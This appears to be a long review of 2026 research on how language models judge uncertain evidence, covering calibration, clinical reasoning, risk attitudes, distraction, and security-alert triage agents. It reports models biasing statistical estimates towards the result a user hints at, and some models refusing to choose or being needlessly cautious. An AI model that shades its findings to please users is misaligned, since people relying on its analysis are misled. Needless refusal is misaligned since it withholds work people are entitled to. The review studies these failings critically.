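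They add tests of *discrimination*, or whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and *coherence*, or whether a set of confidence levels obeys the laws of probability. For example, the chances of all possible answers to a question should add up to 100%.

The main experiment measured the confidence of a single open-weight reasoning model, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, in three ways. The researchers asked it for a probability, measured how strongly it favoured "True" over "False" when checking its answer, or asked it the same question 16 times and counted how often the answers agreed.

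The first two methods gave numbers close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. On 1,500 factual questions, their calibration errors were 0.78 and 0.70, so confidence and accuracy typically differed by 70 points or more. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the model stated a higher probability for the right one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Counting agreement worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.25, and gave the right answer the higher score 83% of the time.

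But agreement failed a test of coherence. Take the question "Where was the director of *Casablanca* born?" A model needs to know who directed the film and where that person was born. If the researchers tell it that the director was Michael Curtiz, it only needs to know where he was born, so it should be at least as confident as before, but on 31% of such questions it was less confident.

The 31% figure probably overstates the problem. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Howard Hawks directed *Casablanca*, and knows where Hawks was born. Asked where the film's director was born, it will confidently give Hawks's birthplace. If it is then told that the director was Michael Curtiz, whose birthplace it doesn't know, it should become less confident. This is consistent with the laws of probability, but the test counts it as a violation. Chance differences between two sets of 16 answers can also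 produce violations. Matta and colleagues argue that the failures aren't sampling noise because another of their measures, sensitivity to rewording, gets worse with more samples, but that doesn't rule out sampling noise in the 31% figure.

The evidence that stated confidence is uninformative is stronger, but it comes from a fairly small model, and the other models in the study are also small or old. Training may contribute to the problem. After further training on human feedback, one 70-billion-parameter model was slightly better calibrated, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from 59% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

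Leading commercial models have shown similar overconfidence on medical images. In an X-ray test reported by The Decoder, several gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, so their confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy.

A model can also drop a well-judged probability when it rewrites a document. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia", in 1,200 clinical documents. When three language models worked on these texts, the share of expressions that kept their original degree of uncertainty was often below half. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" in a summary might reasonably skip a test that "possible pneumonia" would have prompted.

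### How far should one fact move a diagnosis?

A *script concordance test* measures how well doctors weigh a new clue, which is the second part of Bayes' rule. The doctor reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learns one more fact and judges how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. For example, if a patient has chest pain after a long flight and the suspected diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, the doctor might judge whether a swollen calf makes the clot more likely, less likely or neither. An answer usually earns credit according to how many members of a panel of experienced doctors chose it.

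McCoy and colleagues (2025) turned this into a benchmark for language models, with 750 questions from ten datasets covering several countries and medical specialties (PCMed Project, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*). Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the gap between models and doctors to the models' overconfidence.

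ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that the models gave too much weight to trivial details and also failed to revise their conclusions when important information arrived. They seem to have had trouble telling strong evidence from weak. Because these errors run in opposite directions, simply telling a model to be more cautious, or more responsive, would fix one and worsen the other.

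More reasoning didn't necessarily help. In an earlier version of the work, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did worse than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o, although o1-preview usually did better on other medical tests.

A test based on a panel measures agreement with experienced doctors, who can all make the same mistake. A model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly could therefore lose points for disagreeing with them. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because reacting to trivial details is a mistake by any standard.

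Other medical studies are more favourable to models. Epocrates describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. On 143 published cases, it included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. These results are compatible with the concordance tests, because a model can rank the right disease first and still misjudge how much a particular blood test should change the likelihood of a diagnosis, especially when the case contains enough other evidence to make up for the error.

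Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, found a pattern consistent with this. Models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete but struggled early in a case, when there was little information. Newer models generally did better. The models in these studies are now old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Models have become better at forecasting since then, which is a good reason not to assume that current ones would score as poorly.

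### A wrong probability or a taste for risk?

Two analysts may both correctly judge that an alert has a 16% chance of being an attack, yet one locks the account and the other waits. Suppose that missing an attack does ten times as much harm as locking out an innocent employee. If p is the chance of an attack, locking does less harm on average whenever 10p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds about 9%. An analyst who waits at 16% must either weigh the harms differently or be willing to gamble that the alert is false.

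In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how dangerous a model thinks a situation is from how much risk it is willing to take. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100 people flew a simulated drone in unpredictable wind, sorted patients by urgency and managed an investment portfolio. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed their decisions on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. A model's *risk attitude* is its average position on that scale across all levels of perceived danger.

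The method distinguishes inconsistent risk ratings from inconsistent choices at a given rating. Qwen3-Max's danger ratings for the drone varied widely under identical conditions, with a standard deviation about half the average, but it always made the same choice for a given level of danger. Grok 4 had more trouble choosing consistently. When it rated patients as similarly at risk, it made its most common choice only 66% of the time.

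Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues treat this as a single exception to a stable trait. But if one model in six can move from one end of the ranking to the other, an operator can't safely assume that a model that is cautious with patients will also be cautious with drones.

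The drone task is also the weakest of the three. Models rated the danger after flying, so their ratings may reflect how the flight went. The measure of caution compares moves that correct for the wind with moves towards the goal, but a model that flies badly might need more corrections without being more cautious.

The study found that the models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, but six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both varied equally. Eric Jing Du, who leads the Florida research, gave a different impression in October, saying the team had found large variation among models too (gHale, 2026, *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*). He also said that models' attitudes changed significantly after training on human feedback, and that experts who read logs of the models' decisions often misjudged how risky the models were.

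Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tell the model the probabilities so it doesn't have to estimate them. In the basic test, a model chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens, a made-up currency, and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers vary the guaranteed amount to find where the model switches to it from the gamble. A model that cares only about the average switches between 9 and 10, which they record as about 9.5. A lower number means more caution.

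GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models have become neutral about risk because they calculate the average for each choice and pick the higher one. Older models were closer to neutral when the researchers asked them to reason first or showed them all the choices together, both of which make the calculation easier.

Some recent models still change their behaviour according to who benefits:

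| Model | Tokens for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol was not always risk-neutral. In dollar bets, it was neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the average value for a guaranteed amount. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 gave up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. A model that a company tests with small sums could therefore be more cautious with large ones.

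Caution can be reasonable. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions could take a certain return of 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher average but chose the certain return, because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Many human fund managers would agree. However, Opus 5's answers varied more than those of the other leading models when the researchers reworded the basic test or changed its layout, which is harder to defend. Its successor, Opus 5.5, very often refused to choose.

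All of these gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that choices with a very small chance of an extreme outcome need separate study. Many choices in security work are like this, because most alerts are false and a missed attack can be ruinous.

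## Do models use the context that matters and ignore the rest?

An agent judging the 3 a.m. login may have the on-call rota in its context but fail to check it for the engineer's name. It may also be swayed by something irrelevant, such as a manager's remark that he hopes the login is harmless. These failures need different remedies, because telling a model to consider everything in its context might fix the first and make the second worse.

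### Solving the wrong problem

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests the first failure with 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong. Most come from real incidents in areas such as company acquisitions, clinical pharmacy and fraud analysis. The model gets a request and usually a file of documents, with no hint that anything is unusual. The documents contain every fact it needs, and it can run code, so bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain its failures.

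Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria in three groups of five, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks each criterion separately. The mandatory group mostly tests whether the response avoided the mistakes that Maloo expected. A response that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

Here g is the share of the "good-to-have" criteria that the response meets, and i is the share of the "ideal" ones. A response that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the five good-to-have ones and two of the five ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78.

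In one task, a company has offered $180,000 to its favourite candidate for a product manager's job. She replies that another company has offered her $210,000, and she asks for a match. The most the company can pay is $195,000. The file contains four clues about her claim:

- The other company's pay range for the role stops at $205,000.
- She has been in the hiring process for five weeks, although a real competing offer usually forces a decision in two or three.
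- In her interviews she asked about meetings and work-life balance, not money.
- Her equity in her current employer is underwater, so she would lose little by leaving.

According to Maloo, models take her $210,000 claim at face value and jump to offering $195,000 plus benefits. The expected answer is to recognize that she could easily make the claim whether or not it's true and that the company can't verify it, use the clues to judge its credibility, and ask what she cares about before naming a figure. It also involves keeping the $195,000 limit secret, which offering that amount immediately would reveal, and accepting that she may walk away.

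This is good advice, but the clues are weak. A company that badly wants someone may well pay $5,000 above its range, and losing the best candidate could cost more than the extra $15,000. Some of the failures may be disagreements about tactics, because a model that doubted the claim but still chose to offer $195,000 at once would score zero even though it had used the context.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. GPT-5.4 did so on 21.1%, but on only 12.8% at its "xHigh" reasoning setting. On 107 of the tasks, every model failed. Opus 4.6's average score was 83% on the tasks it passed. On the tasks where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, and GPT-5.4 met 55% on the tasks it failed. A reader who judged these failed responses by their thoroughness could easily have accepted them.

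The scoring rule partly explains the low pass rates. If a model met each mandatory criterion 77% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would meet all five only 0.77⁵ = 27% of the time. But the same rule applied to every task, and pass rates still ranged from 0% to 39% in the six categories that depend on other people's hidden motives or incentives, compared with 50% to 75% for ordinary professional work such as financial analysis. (These rates seem to count a task as passed if any of the eight best models passed it.) So the models seem to have particular trouble with unstated motives.

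No people took the test, so we don't know how many professionals would pass. Some of the criteria are also debatable. All 16 models scored zero on a task to write performance goals for a difficult engineer who had once sued an employer. The expected answer treats the goals as future evidence in court and avoids any that depend on his colleagues' cooperation. But one of the good-to-have criteria rewards saying that nobody really expects him to improve, which his lawyer could use against the employer if it were in writing.

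Maloo also writes that the same models explain the relevant ideas correctly when asked directly. That would make this a failure to apply knowledge, like GPT-4.1's failure to deduct a tax that it could describe. However, the study reports no results for this, and Maloo leaves a rerun with explicit hints to future work. Without that rerun, we can't tell whether the models failed to recognise the problem or couldn't have solved it anyway.

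### Should you walk to the car wash?

Simpler questions make the cause easier to find. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,145 requests of this kind, such as one for a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests were full of numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined to go ahead on 54.8% of them, GPT-5.5 on 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 14.4%. The researchers kept requests that had already fooled a strong reasoning model, so these rates don't show how often models make this mistake in everyday use.

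Some models noticed the problem and carried on. GLM-5.1 recognised it in 71% of cases but went ahead anyway in 44%. Opus 4.7 noticed it and went ahead in only 13.5% of cases, and missed it in 31%. Wu and colleagues then asked models about the overlooked condition without the rest of the task, and the models could often state the relevant fact. But the researchers chose cases where the model had already pointed out the problem in its answer, so we would expect it to know the fact. The result is little evidence about cases where a model noticed nothing.

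A right answer can mislead too. A model may say "drive" because it understands that the car has to be there, or because driving is its usual answer to such questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate the two with a matched design of 100 pairs of questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something light. A model that uses this fact should change its choice, so the researchers calculate

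selectivity = P(cautious choice, when the constraint applies) − P(cautious choice, when it doesn't)

The cautious choice is the one that the constraint would require, such as driving to the car wash. A model that always makes it gets every constrained question right, but its selectivity is zero. Four of the ten models show the range, with differences calculated before rounding:

| | Cautious choice, constraint applies | Cautious choice, no constraint | Selectivity |
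|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, but in the half of each pair without the constraint, it was cautious without reason in 18% of cases. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their raters agreed.

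A constraint can affect a model's answer without deciding it. Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it's close. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model favoured walking. That preference fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and needing the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. For the car wash, six of the models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, even though the car has to be driven there at any distance.

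A prompt can also raise accuracy without making a model more selective. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions where constraints applied, but the model's selectivity on the pairs fell slightly. Presumably the prompt made the model more cautious in general.

### Familiar puzzles with different answers

A model can also go wrong because a question resembles one it already knows. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for this in GSM-Symbolic (2024) by changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Scores fell, and they concluded that the models weren't genuinely reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, and after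 accounting for this, half of those changes were no longer significant. So the original test is weak evidence that models rely on memory.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger kind of alteration, which changes the answer. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models averaged 84.9% on 30 genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

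Models varied widely around that average. Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the less likely it was to get the altered version right. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 could each recite 43% of the riddles almost exactly, so knowing a riddle evidently doesn't force a model to repeat the original answer.

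The test is also a little unfair, because asking "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday, stays a night and leaves on Monday could lead a sensible person to look for a trick. Still, the same wording mostly didn't mislead people. A more serious limitation is that the models answered with their extended reasoning switched off.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, compared models with and without such reasoning on probability problems. The 16 configurations averaged 96% on textbook exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best at 84%. The models were nearly perfect on well-known paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problem with a new story. The configurations without reasoning did worst.

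One puzzle reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door without the car, and switching to the last door then wins two times in three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

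If the contestant first chose the valuable sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host had to show the ordinary one. If she chose the car, also 1/3, he had two sheep to pick from and would show the ordinary one half the time. She can't have chosen the ordinary sheep, because the host has just revealed it. So

P(first choice was right) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

She should stay with her first door. Several models told her to switch, which is the famous answer to the original problem.

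### Irrelevant text

Extra text does little harm if it is easy to recognise as irrelevant. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gives open-weight models a four-step deduction and adds rules it doesn't need. Most models stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, and several, including the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B, still got everything right with 128. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 extra rules, so training for reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant text.

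Irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles the information needed to answer the question. In the mathematics problems of *DAGGER* (2026), the most damaging additions were quantities belonging to someone or something closely related to the subject of the question. Irrelevant details lowered the scores of reasoning models by 14 to 20 points and those of ordinary models by up to 41. The reasoning models were all small, and they used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary ones.

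Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar pattern across 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added a random document, to 62.5 when they added an unrelated conversation, and to 48.0 when they added a misleading passage written to resemble the question. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the largest drop in the study, at 81%.

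That last figure is misleading because Lee and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can drag down, and this model scored 0.8% on one of the 11 tests. With an ordinary average, its score falls by 45%, and Gemini's largest drop shrinks from 38% to 29%. These losses are still large, and they vary greatly by task. The misleading passages cut Gemini's score from 84% to 33% on a set of questions about supplied documents, but only from 88% to 83% on contest mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, losing far more on the mathematics than on the documents.

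Even accurate, relevant passages can do harm. In Su and Cardie's study, they made most models less likely to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the newest models in any of these tests, both still often failed on requests designed to fool them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the riddles suggest that a model can largely overcome at least one of these weaknesses.

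### Hinting at the answer

In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026), the irrelevant detail is which result the user hopes to find. The researchers invented price data for six departments in 50 hospitals over five years, during which 18 of the hospitals went through a merger. They set the true effects so that mergers eventually raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The average effect across all six is (8 + 10 + 7)/6, or about 4.17%.

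*Difference-in-differences*, the standard way to analyse such data, compares the price change at merged hospitals with the change at other hospitals. If prices rose by 10% at merged hospitals and 6% at the others, the estimated effect would be 4 percentage points. Because the invented increases built up slowly, a competent analysis that averages over the whole post-merger period gives only about 2%. Allen and Peterson count this as good but not ideal.

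Fourteen models received the same data with three different requests. In the neutral request, the user wanted to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to "show that" they do, or that they do not. Most models answered each version 30 times, but the Gemini models answered 15 times because they cost more to run.

The request for higher prices generally raised the best models' estimates, and the request for no increase pushed them towards zero. The second effect was especially strong in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson publish the sizes only as charts, using the following measure for each department:

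compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under negative pressure) / neutral estimate

A model whose estimate falls from 2% to 0.5% under pressure has a compliance of 0.75, and one whose estimate falls to zero, losing the effect completely, has a compliance of 1. The published scale for the models' average compliance runs from 1 to slightly below zero. A value below zero means the estimate rises a little under pressure.

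The wording also affected the models' methods. They controlled for permanent differences between hospitals most often when the request was neutral. Few recognised that the price rises built up slowly, and those that did were mostly leading models asked to show an increase. Accounting for the slow build-up gives a larger estimate, so here the hint pushed them towards a better analysis.

A request to "show that" prices did not rise is arguably more than a hint. A model that follows instructions well might read it as a request to argue one side, as a lawyer would, and do so. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst could change the presentation but should not change the estimate. That seems right, though it also matters whether the model disclosed that it had chosen a favourable method, which the study did not record. Allen and Peterson also count a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate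 of zero. A model could therefore calculate 1.8% both times, describe it as "no significant effect" the second time, and be scored as if its estimate had fallen to zero.

### Do more accurate models bend further?

Allen and Peterson argue that the skills that make a model accurate may also make it easier to sway. A model that is better at analysis can find more defensible ways to analyse the same data, so it has more opportunities to choose one that gives the answer the user wants. It is also better at working out what the user wants to hear, and training on human ratings may reward it for giving that answer.

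They also give reasons to expect the opposite. Good analysis is largely a matter of separating relevant information from irrelevant, and the user's hopes are clearly irrelevant to what hospitals charged. A model with a sound reason for its estimate should be less likely to change it. Developers also train their leading models to resist manipulation, which might help them resist gentler pressure.

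To test this, Allen and Peterson plotted each model's accuracy under neutral wording against its stability under negative pressure. The leading models were mostly accurate but unstable, and newer models tended to be more accurate and less stable than older ones. They report no correlation coefficient or significance test. Even if the fourteen models were independent, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The models aren't independent, because they come from only four companies, and each company reuses much of its training from one model to the next. The newest models may be easy to sway because of a change in training that happened to coincide with better analysis.

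The compliance measure may also create part of the pattern, because it divides the change in a model's estimate by the neutral estimate, which can make accurate models look unstable. The measure averages over six departments, and the true effect is zero in three of them. Suppose an accurate model estimates 0.2% for one of these three under neutral wording and 0% under pressure. Its compliance there is 1, the same as if a large estimate had fallen to zero, even though the estimate became more accurate. A worse model whose estimate moves by the same amount, from 2% to 1.8%, has a compliance of only 0.1. This can't explain the whole pattern, since the leading models' overall estimates also fell sharply, but it weakens the comparison between models.

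Allen and Peterson repeated the experiment on the same data, with hospitals relabelled as shops and prices as revenue, and got similar results. This shows that the result doesn't depend on medical language or on chance in one set of runs, but not that it would hold for a different kind of analysis. A dataset with no true effect would be a useful addition, because pressure to find nothing would then push models towards the right answer.

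Other studies don't show a consistent trade-off. Avena and colleagues added wrong suggestions to their probability problems. A bare wrong answer reduced accuracy by 11% on average, and a wrong answer with another model's mistaken reasoning reduced it by 34%. How well a model resisted the suggestions was only weakly related to its accuracy without them. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the most accurate without suggestions but were very easy to mislead, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant. In the car-wash tests, stronger models were generally better at ignoring irrelevant numbers. A model could well become better at ignoring stray numbers and worse at ignoring its user's wishes, because training rewards attention to those wishes.

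Results from fourteen models on one dataset show that, in early 2026, choosing the most accurate model didn't protect users from getting the answer they hinted at. The sample is too limited to show whether accuracy itself makes models easier to sway. Allen and Peterson suggest running the same analysis three times, once asking the model to confirm the claim, once to refute it and once simply to test it. If the estimates differ by more than they do across repeated runs with the same wording, the wording is affecting the result.

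## Can models judge security alerts from incomplete evidence?

Companies run software that watches their networks and raises an alert when an event matches a rule. *Alert triage* means deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it to an analyst. A large security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles these alerts, may get tens of thousands a day, and only a tiny fraction come from real break-ins. Passing on too many harmless alerts wastes the analysts' time. A *false negative*, a real attack judged harmless, is more dangerous because nobody may look at the closed alert again.

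An alert rarely contains enough information to settle whether the activity is malicious. Suppose a mail server records seven successful logins to one employee's account in three minutes, all from the same address inside the company. If her mail program reconnects whenever the wireless signal drops, the logins are normal. If the company's staff only read mail in a web browser, the logins could come from a script using her stolen password. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmless case a *benign trigger*, meaning that the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate on that network. Triage therefore depends on context, and it is often uncertain too, because the local records may fit both explanations.

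### Being given the evidence or having to find it

Two tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how well models do this. In SIABench, which Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, released in March, the agent gets the relevant evidence along with the alert. The evidence is a packet capture, a recording of network traffic, which the researchers cut into pieces of about 10,000 packets. The agent can run analysis tools on the recording, and has to say whether the alert is a true or false positive. The alerts come from two public datasets:

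| Model | First set: attacks recognised | First set: harmless alerts recognised | Second set: attacks recognised | Second set: harmless alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

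GPT-5 classified 98% of the first hundred alerts correctly, but fifty harmless alerts are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. A model that wrongly escalated 5% of harmless alerts would still have about an 8% chance of getting all fifty right. When attacks are rare, a 5% error rate is enough to make most escalations false, as the earlier Bayes' rule calculation showed. The first dataset also stores attack and harmless traffic in separate recordings. A model could therefore do well by recognising an attack anywhere in the recording, without working out which event raised the alert.

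ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues released in October, makes the agent find the evidence. It replays four days of recorded activity on a company network, including a staged attack, through a searchable store of logs and alerts. The agent sees one alert and decides what else to look up, such as other alerts from the same machine or other activity by the same user. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) come from the attack and 1,022 are harmless. The researchers tested five standard ways of organising the investigation, all with GPT-4.1:

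| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a vote | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 70.2% |

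The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine can be calculated from the paper's other counts. The simplest approach did best and used about 5,000 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification did worst and used about 33,000.

The two tests use different models, networks, tools and kinds of alert, so they can't establish that models judge evidence well but search for it badly. Their accuracy scores are also hard to compare because the proportion of attacks differs. Direct-Prompt was right on about 93% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, close to GPT-5's 98%, but an agent that closed every alert unread would have been right on 82%. A controlled comparison would give one model the same alerts with and without the relevant records, which neither study does.

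Each study contains some evidence on the question, though. In ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack alerts, but Direct-Prompt still closed 35 of these and ReAct closed 41. Poor searching was therefore only part of the problem. SIABench also includes 25 longer investigations, in which the agent answers a series of questions about a real incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 8 incidents. One common reason was that an early mistake, such as failing to extract a malicious file, made later questions impossible to answer.

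### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues also analysed all 6,235 investigations and found that agents were much more likely to close an attack alert if their searches had returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which it found no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which it found some. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent searched the wrong place or time period. In this benchmark, an empty result was almost useless as a sign that an alert was harmless, though agents treated it as reassurance. Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 937 of these (81.6%) were harmless. Since 82.0% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, the agents would have done just as well by closing alerts at random.

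Further searching often made this worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not account for all of this difference, because an attack that leaves few related records may be harder to recognise anyway. Finding no records also can't explain most of the missed attacks, because the agent had found at least one record in 391 of the 602 cases where it closed an attack alert.

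Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One review method, Self-Refine, corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes. Another, Chain-of-Verification, corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132. Self-Refine mostly escalated alerts it had been about to close, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification stopped escalating attacks it had already caught, and the number of attacks it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

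Both approaches were right on about 90% of alerts before the review, so changing decisions at random would have made about nine correct decisions wrong for every mistake it fixed. The reviews made about five wrong for every one they fixed, so they were slightly better than chance at finding mistakes, but far from good enough to be worth doing. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records since its first decision, so it was only reinterpreting what it had already seen.

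The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though closing it ends the investigation. The number of searches before closing was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before escalating, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before closing. None of the five required a more thorough search before closing, so the fault seems to lie as much in how people set up the agents as in the model.

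### An agent to argue the other side

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the work between three language-model agents and an ordinary program:

1. The Strategist decides what to look up. The program runs each search, retries it if it fails, and records separately whether it failed or found nothing.
2. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a proposed decision and cite the evidence for it.
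3. The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in total. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was complete enough.

The example of the seven logins to one mail account comes from the benchmark. The Strategist was 95% confident that they were an attack. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same record. The logins were in fact harmless, and the Judge closed the alert.

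With the same model and alerts as before, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five standard approaches. Most of this increase was necessary, because 18.0% of the alerts came from the attack. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms. But if AIDA escalated harmless alerts at the same rate on a network where one alert in a thousand came from an attack, analysts would get about twelve false alarms for every real one. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the cheapest standard approach.

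The debate between the agents can't explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating, so the Strategist's proposals alone would have missed the same seven attack alerts. In a test on 300 of the alerts, a version with no Adversary or Judge caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

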